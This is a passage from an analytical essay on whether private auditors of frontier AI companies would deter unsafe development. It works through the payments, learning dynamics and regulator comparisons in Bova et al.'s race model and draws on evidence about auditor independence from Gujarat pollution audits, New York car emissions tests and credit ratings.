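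The range is narrower if good auditors are better at catching careless companies. It runs from 1 to 6.25 at a detection rate of 0.4, but only from 1 to 1.56 at a rate of 0.8. A very good auditor catches so many careless companies that it can keep most of its pay even if it deters none of them.

The upper limit on g is less certain than the lower one. In an appendix, Bova et al. report that good auditing pays at g = 2 even when companies are careless, but their payoff table implies a loss, because −1 + 2 × 0.36 is −0.28. The appendix result would make sense if an auditor lost its pay only for the company it missed and kept its pay for the one it caught. The squared term (0.36) would then be p_h, a good auditor would net 0.2 at g = 2, and the upper limit would be 1.67 instead of 2.8. The main example, g = 1.2, is within the range either way.

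A government would find the lower limit harder to deal with in practice, because it has to know what good audits cost. If it pays 1.2 and the extra cost is 25% higher than it estimated, good auditors lose money, nobody invests, and the payment buys only token audits. AI companies and their auditors know these costs better than the government, and the costs change with every new kind of model. Paying too little is also the more serious mistake for case A. Bova et al. find that the average benefit to society jumps as g passes 1 and declines when g is too high.

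The lower limit on the payment, g, rises if bad auditors sometimes catch careless companies, because those auditors then keep some of their pay. If p_l is the chance that a bad auditor catches a careless company, g must be above 1/(1 − p_l²). A payment of 1.2 is enough only if bad auditors catch fewer than about 41% of careless companies.

### How the market develops over time

The reasoning so far assumes that auditors and companies work out their best strategy in advance. Bova et al. also consider what happens if auditors and companies instead learn by copying each other, as in the original race model by Han and colleagues.

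They imagine 50 auditors and 50 companies. The chance that one of them copies a randomly chosen peer of the same kind is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the peer's payoff minus its own and β is the learning rate. With β = 0.02, a company copies a peer that earns the same amount half the time. It copies one that earns 50 more per round 73% of the time, and one that earns 50 less 27% of the time. Mistakes are therefore possible but uncommon when the stakes are high.

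Bova et al. assume that auditors and companies try new strategies so rarely that each one has either spread to everyone or died out before the next appears. As a result, all auditors almost always use the same strategy, and all companies almost always use the same strategy as each other. With two types of auditor and three types of company, the market has six possible states.

The next step is to calculate how likely a single newcomer is to take over its population of size Z. This fixation probability is

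1 / (1 + Σ exp(−β × [f(1) + … + f(j)])),

where the sum Σ runs over j from 1 to Z − 1, and f(k) is the newcomer strategy's advantage in payoff when k players use it. If the strategy has no advantage, every term in the sum is 1 and the probability is 1/Z, or 2% for a population of 50. In case A with bad auditors, a single careless company takes over a careful population 23% of the time, while a single careful company has practically no chance in a careless one. With good auditors, a single careful company takes over a careless population 31% of the time.

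These probabilities give the chance of moving from any of the six states to any other. They define a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Its stationary distribution gives the share of time the market spends in each state over the long run.

Under the bounty incentive, the market in the dilemma zone ends up with bad auditors and careless companies, and almost never leaves that state. Raising the bounty to 3 would change little. In case A, if auditors nearly always copied a better-paid peer, companies would still be careless about 95% of the time. For most of that time, companies would be willing to be careful if their auditor were good, but no auditor would gain by becoming good.

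Under the vigilant incentive, the most common state in case A has good auditors and conditional companies. This state eventually ends because conditional and always-careful companies behave identically under a good auditor, so companies can drift from one strategy to the other by chance. Once all companies are always careful, auditors can cut their costs and keep their pay. When auditors become bad, careless companies take over. The market stays there until companies happen to drift back to being conditional, which makes good auditing profitable again.

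If auditors respond sharply to differences in pay, the market in case A spends about 60% of its time with good auditors and conditional companies, and about a third with bad auditors and always-careless companies. These figures are recalculated from the payoffs above and do not appear in the text of Bova et al. The vigilant incentive is much better than the bounty, but a third of the time is still a lot for companies to be careless if that could cause a catastrophe. Paying auditors 4 instead of 1.2 would keep companies careful about 95% of the time, since good auditing would then pay even in a careless market. But auditors would also stay good in case B, where they would slow companies down without deterring them.

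Whether this drift would happen in reality depends on how companies and auditors make decisions. An auditor that planned ahead would know that its clients were careful only because of its work, so it would not cut its costs. In the version of the model with forward-looking players, all auditors in case A are good once g is above 1. The imitation model is more relevant if managers forget why their clients are behaving well, which is easy when nothing has gone wrong for years.

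### What happens when the assumptions change

In the journal appendix, Bova et al. vary the assumptions behind the vigilant incentive one at a time. The most important test for frontier AI reduces the number of companies from 50 to 10. Companies' behaviour then becomes more random, and auditors respond to it less well. More auditors invest where the risk is low, and fewer invest in the dilemma zone, where society needs them. The incentive still reduces unsafe behaviour, but Bova et al. warn that auditing alone may not be enough to protect society from large companies' systems.

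Reducing the number of auditors to 10 has no effect in the model, but the model's auditors do not compete for clients. Bova et al. expect that if they did, having few auditors would mean an even smaller proportion of good ones.

Slower, more erratic or less accurate learning also makes the incentive less effective. The cost of good audits affects the incentive too. If good and bad audits were equally profitable, good auditing would become normal everywhere, including where society would prefer speed. If the extra cost of a good audit is larger than the government's payment, the incentive fails.

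Another test splits the payment between the vigilant incentive and bounties. With 10% of the money in bounties, the system still works, though slightly less well. With 20%, it collapses. Bova et al. take this as a warning against mixing the two, but the payoffs suggest that the vigilant part simply became too small. When the total is 1.2 and 20% goes to bounties, the vigilant part is only 0.96, which is less than the extra cost of a good audit, and an auditor with conditional clients collects no bounties to make up the difference. With 10% in bounties, the vigilant part is 1.08, which is just enough. If the government raised the total to 1.5, 20% could go to bounties and the vigilant part would be 1.2 again. The test therefore shows that bounties waste money in this setting, but it doesn't show that a small bounty would ruin an adequately funded system.

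Bova et al. also add a penalty for auditors that negligently fail to prevent a disaster. A large enough penalty eliminates bad auditing except where the risk of disaster is very low. They think this could be cheaper than punishing AI companies, because an auditor doesn't stand to win the huge prize that a developer does, so a much smaller fine would influence it. But if the penalty falls on good auditors too often, there may be no auditors left.

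### Doubts about putting this into practice

Even a bounty large enough to attract good auditors would tempt them to invent or exaggerate findings. The temptation is strongest when companies are behaving well, since an honest auditor then earns nothing. Bova et al. argue that false findings would ruin the reputation of the whole system and encourage unsafe behaviour. A government could punish false accusations, but in the policing model of *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime*, stronger penalties for wrongful arrest can increase crime, even though they protect innocent people. Weaker penalties also undermine deterrence, because they lead to worse investigations.

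Bounties could also turn auditors and AI companies into enemies. Many of the people who care most about AI safety work inside the companies, and auditors need their cooperation. Bova et al. add that a government could accidentally create the same incentive as a bounty if it rated auditors higher for reporting more problems and these ratings decided who got future work. Bova et al. suggest rating auditors on their truthfulness instead.

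The vigilant incentive may instead discourage auditors from taking part. At g = 1.2, a good auditor makes a profit of 0.2 on each careful company. If it misses one careless company and loses the 1.2, it is left with a loss of 1, which cancels its profit on five careful ones. An auditor of frontier AI might not have five other clients, so a single mistake could put even a competent firm out of business. Investors would want a higher return for taking that risk.

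Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less money than the companies they check, so the risk of lawsuits may also lead them to refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which need it most. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors that act in good faith and follow established best practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue. Such protection would be compatible with the vigilant incentive if it covered lawsuits but still let the government take back its payment when an auditor misses a problem.

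The state also has to keep paying for deterrence. If five frontier developers each needed an audit like Larkspur's, a payment of 1.2 would come to $60 million, and in a good year the auditors would catch no one. The sum is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe, but a government might find it hard to defend in a budget debate. Taxpayers, AI companies or their customers would have to pay, and Bova et al. do not settle which.

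AI companies might pay more for a respected auditor if this helped them win customers' trust, which would reduce the amount the government has to pay. Bova et al. also suggest combining auditors with voluntary agreements in which companies promise each other to do their safety work and accept punishment if they don't. In earlier work by Han and colleagues, such agreements increased safe behaviour without holding back companies in races where society preferred speed. Good auditors would make these promises more believable because they would be likely to catch a company that broke one. The government could then keep its own payments low. But companies would agree only to precautions that benefited them as a group, so the government would still have to set requirements covering harm to everyone else.

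## Auditors against a government regulator when the risk is unknown

A government could spend its auditing budget on its own inspectors instead of private auditors. Bova et al. compare the two options in their model of the AI race, and no later model appears to repeat the comparison. Proposals for other private schemes tend to leave open how they compare with a government regulator. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), for instance, argues for insurers over newly created auditors because insurance is a mature industry with experienced firms, but it does not compare insurers in depth with direct government supervision.

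### Cases A and B under both arrangements

Bova et al. assume that good auditors and government inspectors are equally capable. Both catch 60% of careless companies and slow the ones they catch to half the normal safe speed. But auditors do good audits only if it pays. They receive the vigilant incentive, a payment of 1.2 per company that the government takes back if they miss a careless one. The government regulator keeps inspecting just as well whatever the companies do.

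The table gives the two companies' combined winnings per round when the prize is worth 100 per round. Case A has a speed gain of 1.5 and a disaster risk of 60%, and case B has a speed gain of 4 and a disaster risk of 50%. The figures here and below follow from the model's payoffs, as corrected earlier, and do not appear in the paper. The figures for the auditor market depend on the assumption that auditors respond sharply to differences in pay.

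| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60 | 200 |
| Government regulator | 100 | 128 |
| Auditor market | about 87 | about 196 |

In case A, the regulator keeps companies careful almost all the time, while the auditor market does so about two thirds of the time because auditors sometimes grow complacent.

In case B, a 60% detection rate cannot deter anyone. The regulator catches both competitors in 36% of races, and neither then wins anything, so combined winnings fall from 2 to 1.28 times the prize per round. Auditors in the same position lose money and stop checking. The companies then race almost as if there were no auditors, which is what society prefers in this version of the model.

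Bova et al. find that, across the whole range of risks and speeds, the regulator removes all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone but does a lot of harm where society prefers speed. They conclude that auditors are much better at balancing underregulation against overregulation when the government does not know which kind of race it faces.

The regulator is ahead by about 13 in case A and behind by about 68 in case B. If these were the only two possibilities, a government should choose the regulator only if it was at least 84% sure of being in case A. The case for the auditors would be stronger if everyone planned ahead instead of learning by imitation. The auditors would then be good all the time in case A, matching the regulator's 100, and would still beat the regulator in case B.

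### What it means for auditors to give up

Bova et al. write that auditors do better outside the dilemma zone "because they can fail". If auditors are deterring nobody, they find out when the government takes back their pay, and they stop investing. This safeguard works without anyone having to measure the risk or the speed gain.

However, this only shows that auditors cannot change the companies' behaviour, and there can be two reasons for that. Suppose the speed gain is 2 and the disaster risk is 60%. Two careful companies win 100 between them and two careless ones win 80, so society wants safety. Auditors who caught 60% of careless companies could bring it about. If the best available tools catch only 40%, companies stay careless and the auditors give up, just as they do in case B. Here they leave because their tools are too weak, although society still needs them. (A regulator with the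 same tools would do even worse, since its penalties would reduce the companies' winnings to 67 without making them careful.)

The public may also struggle to notice that auditors have given up. When good audits stop paying, an auditor in the model keeps its licence and sells cheap audits that find nothing, so Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, could still show its customers a certificate. Bova et al. warn that captured regulation can be worse than none because it acts as a "smokescreen" and discourages decision makers from stepping in. Token audits could have the same effect without any capture. A government could reduce this danger by publishing how often it takes payments back, since a sudden rise would show that auditors had stopped deterring anyone.

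### Beliefs about risk and speed

The value of being able to give up depends on how often society prefers speed. Bova et al. find the best detection rate and payment by averaging the benefits of auditing over speed gains from 1 to 5 and disaster risks from 0 to 100%, treating all values in each range as equally likely.

At a speed gain of s, society prefers speed when the risk is below 1 − 1/s. The dilemma zone covers the next 2/(3s) of the range of risks, and companies are careful without any checks in the remaining 1/(3s). The average of 1/s over speed gains from 1 to 5 is ln(5)/4, or about 0.40. Society therefore prefers speed in about 60% of races, about 27% are in the dilemma zone, and companies are careful without any checks in about 13%.

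The upper limit of 5 matters a lot. Skipping safety work can make a company five times as fast only if that work takes up 80% of its time. The next table shows the effect of lower limits. The last three columns give average combined winnings, assuming that auditors plan ahead and companies always settle on the risk-dominant strategy.

| Range of speed gains | Society prefers speed | Dilemma zone | Careful anyway | No checks | Government regulator | Auditor market |
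|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 161 | 123 | 170 |
| 1 to 2 | 31% | 46% | 23% | 94 | 94 | 110 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 19% | 54% | 27% | 85 | 94 | 103 |

With the widest range of speed gains, a regulator that never relaxes is considerably worse than no regulator. With gains of up to 2 it makes no difference on average, and with gains of up to 1.5 it helps. The auditor market does better in every row because auditors who plan ahead slow companies down only when doing so deters them. If auditors instead learn by imitation, the market loses some of its benefit in the dilemma zone, and a government that was nearly certain of being in that zone would do better to inspect companies itself.

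Even auditors might not be worth having in the example behind case B, language models that spread misinformation. The risk there probably falls outside the dilemma zone, so Bova et al. expect auditing to mainly cause overregulation. But auditors would do little harm, because most of them would give up.

The dilemma zone matters more if risk rises with speed, because it includes both a 50% risk at a speed gain of 1.5 and an 80% risk at a speed gain of 4. Bova et al. also mention the contrary view that risk might not rise much with speed, because companies can direct their safety work better when a new capability is close.

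Views on the actual risk differ widely. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, that puts the chance of permanently losing control of AI at 75% if development proceeds at full speed from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), by contrast, argues that market forces will lead companies to keep making their systems safer voluntarily. It notes that self-regulation works especially well when users can see the improvement, which is seldom true of protection against a catastrophe.

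If the model's disaster risk were 75%, the race would be in the dilemma zone for any speed gain between about 1.3 and 4. The 75% figure covers a whole period of development, though, while the model's risk comes from one company's decision to skip safety work. If the risk were 10%, the race would be in the zone only if safety work took up less than 10% of development time. By this reckoning, society should accept a 10% chance of disaster to avoid spending 15% of development time on safety. The model leads to this conclusion only because it leaves out people outside the company, and the conclusion would be strange if the disaster could kill them.

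### Harm to outsiders

To count outsiders as well, suppose that each disaster also does harm H to everyone except the companies. When both companies are careless, society's total per round is their winnings minus this harm:

(p·s·B − p_r·s·H) / W.

Society prefers two careful companies, who win B/W between them and harm nobody, when

H/B > (p·s − 1) / (p_r·s).

In case B, the right-hand side is 1/2, so society prefers safety once the harm exceeds half the prize. If the speed gain is 4 but the disaster risk is only 1%, society prefers safety once the harm exceeds 74 times the prize. With a hypothetical prize of $100 billion, that threshold would be $7.4 trillion. A catastrophe could do more damage than this, so even a small risk can justify a lot of delay.

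The next table repeats the comparison between the regulator and the auditor market with harm to outsiders included.

| Harm to outsiders | Case A: regulator | Case A: auditors | Case B: regulator | Case B: auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 87 | 128 | 196 |
| Half the prize | 100 | 72 | 64 | 99 |
| Equal to the prize | 100 | 57 | 0 | 3 |
| Twice the prize | 100 | 27 | −128 | −190 |

In case A, the regulator's lead grows quickly, because every period of complacent auditing now exposes outsiders to disasters. In case B, companies under the regulator win 36% less often and cause 36% fewer disasters. Constant enforcement therefore beats absent auditors once the harm is larger than the prize, because each careless race then does more harm than good.

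In case B, neither auditors nor a regulator would make companies careful at a detection rate of 60%. A rate of 90% would, and the total would then be 100 however large the harm. Good auditors could achieve this as well as a regulator could, because auditing is worthwhile once it deters companies. Including outsiders therefore strengthens the case for better detection, and also the case for a regulator when detection is too weak to deter companies.

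Who bears the harm also affects what it implies when auditors give up. Auditors leave when careless development is so profitable that the threat of being caught does not deter companies. Their departure is a fairly good sign that society would also prefer speed if the harm falls on the companies themselves. But when it falls on other people, high private profits don't show what society would prefer, and auditors may leave the races that are most dangerous to everyone else.

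Bova et al. ran two versions of the auditor market that include wider harm. In one, disasters harm outsiders. When this harm is about 20% of society's benefit from getting new AI capabilities as soon as possible, auditing improves welfare much more than it does when the harm is left out. If the harm is large enough, overregulation is no longer an important concern, and the government can justify paying auditors more, aiming for higher detection rates, and fining negligent auditors. Bova et al. explain that companies behave exactly as they did without the harm, because neither they nor their auditors have any reason to take it into account. Auditing improves welfare more only because each disaster it prevents would have done more harm.

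In the other version, a disaster hurts all the companies, for example by provoking a political backlash against the industry. The dilemma zone becomes larger, but companies are easier to deter because they have more to lose. Auditing also becomes more valuable. However, the published comparison with a government regulator uses the version without these wider harms, so it leaves out the conditions most favourable to constant enforcement.

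### A regulator that can relax

The government regulator does badly in case B because it must keep inspecting, whereas an auditor may stop once it sees that enforcement has no effect. If the regulator likewise stopped punishing companies wherever punishment failed to make them careful, it would still achieve 100 in case A and would achieve 200 in case B, slightly more than the auditor market in both cases.

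The government would have the information to do this. Under the vigilant incentive, it has to find out which companies were careless so that it can take back their payments. If it knows that companies remain careless under strict auditing, it can draw the same conclusion as the auditors. The auditors' advantage in the model therefore comes from the different rules the two bodies follow. Evidence from other industries is needed to judge whether real regulators would ever relax in this way.

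Under either arrangement, a rule of this kind gives companies a reason to resist enforcement if they know it will stop once it appears useless. In case A, they would gain nothing as a group by resisting, because two careful companies earn more than two careless ones. In case B with large harm to outsiders, they would gain a lot, and the outsiders would suffer the harm.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator that relaxes or tightens its rules as it learns more about the danger. A company scales up a technology that may turn out good or bad, and it cannot undo what it has already done. The company and the regulator both learn by watching the technology in use and by waiting. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares less than society about the harm or gains more from success.

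The regulator uses only its own information to work out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, and makes that the speed limit. It revises the limit as it learns more. Companies may go more slowly without penalty. A company that does so has probably seen a reason for caution, and its slower pace also benefits society by preserving the option of stopping. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the company knows or wants within these assumptions. They also prove that this is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would always want to follow through on later, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels.

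For Larkspur, an adaptive speed limit might mean permission to offer a model to a limited number of customers, and then to more of them after a few months if no serious problems had appeared. A public regulator could do this without private auditors. But the proof covers a single company, so it leaves out the race that creates the dilemma zone. The regulator must also be able to see how far the company has gone and stop it from going further, which is a much stronger power than slowing it to half speed.

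A rule can also be designed to slow companies down only when the danger is high. Gan analyses a proposal from the AI Futures Project to cap the danger from each company at a set level per month, for example a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe. A company below the cap can develop as fast as it likes. One that reaches the cap must slow down just enough to stay below it and move the spare computing power into safety research. The cap requires someone to measure the danger, and the proposal assigns this to third-party assessors. Rules that fix how much computing power goes to safety research are easier to check, but they cause the same delay whether the danger is large or small.

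Gan also considers what happens if the government promises to limit the delay so that a foreign rival cannot catch up. In his main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and the government allows a delay of up to 12 more, for a total of 30 months. The most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without better safety methods, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, and the work takes 17.2 months in total. The government can therefore keep its promises on both safety and delay only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, since 17.2 is 57% of 30.

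One policy that keeps both promises reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Still, the result raises a problem that the race model leaves out. Even a regulator that knew the risk exactly could delay development for too long or too little, because it might not know how much the extra time would improve safety.

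Government regulators can also become lax. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models users, developers, regulators and media commentators, and each regulator in the model can save money by not enforcing the rules. If a public regulator in case A became complacent as often as the auditors do, it would no longer have an advantage over them.

### Unequal detection rates

Bova et al. assume the same detection rate for the regulator and the auditors to make the comparison fair. But the main argument for private auditors is that they would be better at finding problems, and the main argument for public inspectors is that they would have better access and no paying client. The table below shows how a regulator's results change with its detection rate. For comparison, the auditor market achieves about 87 in case A and 196 in case B when good auditors have a detection rate of 60%.

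| Regulator's detection rate | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55 | 182 |
| 60% | 100 | 128 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 |

At 30%, the regulator is worse than the auditors in both cases. It catches too few companies to deter them in case A, and its penalties leave them with less than the 60 they would win with no checks. It needs a rate somewhat over 40% to keep companies reliably careful in case A. Raising the rate further doesn't help in case A and makes case B worse, unless there is harm to outsiders.

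A government is unlikely to be equally good at every kind of check. Stein and colleagues would divide the work by its sensitivity and, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes, by the number of audits needed. That report lists private organisations that already test models, including METR, Apollo Research and Gray Swan AI, while government AI safety institutes act as public auditors. Giving each arrangement a single detection rate obscures these differences. Private auditors might well be better at finding common faults but worse at finding those that only someone with secret information would recognise.

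The source of the evidence matters too. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) distinguishes documents that a company controls from evaluations that a regulator controls. In its model, companies do more to prevent harm when they are more exposed to independent audits, and society benefits as long as they were doing too little before. EU law uses both kinds of evidence. It requires companies to document their work and lets the EU's AI Office demand information and run evaluations.

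The assumption of equal detection is also inconsistent. The government catches 60% of careless companies when it acts as the regulator, but every careless company that an auditor misses when it oversees an auditor market. Timing could explain the difference. Bova et al. expect the government to find out what auditors missed by monitoring AI incidents, and carelessness is easier to see after something has gone wrong. This could work for frequent, minor harms. With a catastrophe, the government would learn too late that the auditor had failed, and an auditor that expected no incident for years would have little reason to fear losing its pay.

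### A market with very few companies

Auditors and the regulator are both less effective when there are fewer AI companies, though the regulator still does better in case A. There, reducing the number of companies from 50 to 10 lowers the share of time that they are careful from about 67% to 56% under auditors, and from practically 100% to 89% under the regulator. This happens because a strategy can spread to everyone in a small group by luck, even if it earns less.

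Frontier AI has even fewer companies than that. If they plan ahead instead of copying each other, their number doesn't affect these results, but it would matter in ways the model leaves out. For instance, Bova et al. note that a few large companies could collude more easily.

In the race model, companies stay in the race however strict the auditor is, but real companies could also leave. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a single AI provider whose system other firms adapt for their own products. A moderate audit requirement for the provider always helps when those firms also spend something on safety, but one that is too strict may drive the provider out of the market. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so driving one out would be serious overregulation, and either private auditors or a government regulator could do it.

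### Agreements between the companies

A small number of companies can also negotiate with each other. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, added this possibility to the original race. Before two companies start, each can offer to do its safety work if the other does too. If both accept, a company that breaks the agreement faces a penalty. If either refuses, both can skip safety work without punishment.

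The most successful strategy in much of the dilemma zone is to offer an agreement, keep it, punish a rival that breaks it, and skip safety work if the rival will not agree. In case A, two companies that follow this strategy earn 50 each. If one of them meets a rival that refuses to agree, both skip safety work and earn 30 each, so the company that wanted an agreement is no worse off than its rival. It avoids what usually happens to careful companies, which pay for safety and lose the race. Companies that make agreements therefore do better on average, and the practice spreads.

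In case B, each company would get 50 under an agreement and 100 by racing without one, so companies refuse agreements and nobody punishes them. Companies in the model want an agreement exactly when society wants safety, which is when p·s is below 1. Agreements that everyone kept would therefore achieve 100 in case A and 200 in case B, and the government would not need to know the risk. When Han and colleagues instead allowed punishment of every careless company, without letting companies opt out of an agreement, overregulation returned in races where society preferred speed.

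The scheme fails if companies can cheat with little penalty. Han and colleagues test a penalty that slows a cheater from 1.5 times the safe speed to half of it. If the honest company slows by 30% when it punishes the cheater, it continues at 0.7 times the safe speed and stays ahead. If punishing the cheater stops the honest company entirely, the cheater still wins, and some companies keep making promises they do not intend to keep. An outside institution can impose the penalty instead, with similar results, so the honest company does not have to slow down.

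Companies must also be able to tell whether others are keeping their promises. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies a race in which progress at the frontier creates a risk of disaster for every company. When this risk is high compared with profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If companies cannot observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the others will give up first. Auditors who checked agreements to stop would therefore be useful even where companies want to be careful but distrust each other.

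Agreements still leave outsiders unprotected. Even if the harm to outsiders in case B were ten times the prize, the companies would earn twice as much by refusing to agree. Han and colleagues also model only pairs of companies, but a real agreement among four developers might collapse because a fifth refused to join.

Bova et al. describe auditors and government regulation as "complements rather than substitutes". The auditor market in their model depends on a government that sets the targets, understands the newest AI systems and can find out independently what auditors have missed. A government with those abilities could inspect at least some companies itself, leaving routine checks to auditors and keeping its own inspectors for races in which auditors have given up and a disaster would mostly hurt other people.

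## Whether auditors chosen and paid by AI companies stay independent

In the race model, auditors keep their clients whatever they report, but under most proposals for an auditor market, AI companies would choose and pay their own auditors and could replace them. Supporters expect competition for clients to raise quality, because an auditor with faster or more accurate tests can take business from its rivals. The 2026 AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this arrangement gives auditors a financial reason to lower their standards, because a developer that mainly wants a certificate will look for the auditor most likely to grant one.

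The temptation is greater for an auditor with few clients. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, is one of its auditor's five equal clients and would certainly leave after a bad report. An honest bad report then costs the auditor a fifth of its income. A falsely favourable report keeps Larkspur as a client, but the auditor loses its licence and all its income if the government finds out. If the auditor cares only about money, it gains by lying when the chance of discovery is below 20%. That threshold would be 1% with 100 clients and 50% with two. Since there are only a handful of frontier developers, their auditors would have few clients and could lose much of their income by upsetting one.

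### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors of industrial plants were chosen and paid.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The court that created the system foresaw the conflict of interest, so auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

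These safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At the lower price, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely looked at them.

The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers picked the auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

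Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare how honestly auditors reported in the two groups. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' dust and soot readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
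| Engineers' dust and soot readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so they were evidently capable of honest audits all along.

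About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Only the worst polluters cleaned up, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. Honest audits of AI companies would likewise do little if the government ignored most of the faults they found.

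The experiment shows that certification and limits on repeat business can fail when clients choose and pay their auditors and nobody checks the results. That lesson probably applies to AI, but the reform's success is harder to transfer. The engineers who checked the auditors could repeat a measurement with the same equipment and compare it with a fixed legal limit. Nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring whether a model would help a terrorist, and two competent testers might disagree in good faith. The plants were also small or medium-sized businesses, while a frontier developer can offer an auditor far more money or fight a regulator in court for years. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the auditors might eventually have colluded with the engineers.

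### Car emissions tests in New York

The Gujarat experiment did not vary how many auditors competed for each plant. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied the effect of competition using 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 licensed testing stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010.

New York State fixes the price of a car test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so stations cannot compete on price. Most also repair cars, which is worth much more to them than the test fee. For example, servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost an estimated $2,200 a year, and shops typically keep about half of their repair income after direct costs. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

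Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for differences in the cars and their locations. Only 7% of cars failed, so about one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed for each extra rival. The first rival had the largest effect, but the pass rate kept rising with each additional rival up to about the sixth.

Stations near rivals might have differed in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs that competition itself raised pass rates. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Competition also did not affect results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch to another station. Newly opened stations, which had to win customers, responded more strongly to nearby rivals than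 established stations did.

Competition also raised pass rates more where cheating was easier. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer just before the test, but this also resets the computer's self-checks. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one for newer cars, so the trick was harder to use on the newer cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate for the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had practically no effect for the newer ones.

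This last result is a problem for auditor markets. A standard test that is hard to manipulate can remove the harm from competition, but Hadfield and Clark's plan lets auditors devise their own tests so that they can innovate, which also lets them devise tests that are easier to pass. A government could reduce this danger by requiring every auditor to run a small set of common tests and letting them compete on the rest, although developers might then train their models to pass the common ones.

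AI auditors could face much stronger pressure to be lenient than testing stations do, because losing a frontier developer could ruin an auditor, while losing one driver costs a station very little. But a government could easily notice if one of five developers changed its auditor, whereas New York could not watch every driver who went elsewhere for a second test. The government could require the developer to explain the change and ask the old auditor what it had found.

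Having fewer AI auditors would not be enough to make them honest. Each extra rival had only a small effect on car inspection stations in New York. Earlier studies of an older type of test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. Even a station with no rival nearby may want to please a customer who will need repairs.

### Credit ratings and reputation

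The market for credit ratings is closer to the market for frontier AI audits. A few large agencies grade companies' debt by how likely the companies are to repay it, the companies usually pay for the grades, and mistakes can take years to show. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

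*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how that growth affected the two older rating agencies. The older agencies' ratings became more favourable as Fitch's market share rose. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a rating one step higher for about one company in five, or one in nine after also controlling for changes in the companies' finances.

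The ratings also became less informative. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer investments, compared with only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. Ratings also became worse at explaining the interest rates that investors demanded.

Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition caused this by making a good reputation less valuable. An agency that gives an honest but unwelcome rating may lose business now, but it hopes to earn more later because investors trust it. It has less reason to be honest if a new rival is going to take much of that later business. Becker and Milbourn do not think companies caused this by shopping around for ratings. Moody's and S&P rated nearly all public corporate bonds in the United States whether the company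 paid or not, so a company could not escape a bad rating by refusing to buy it.

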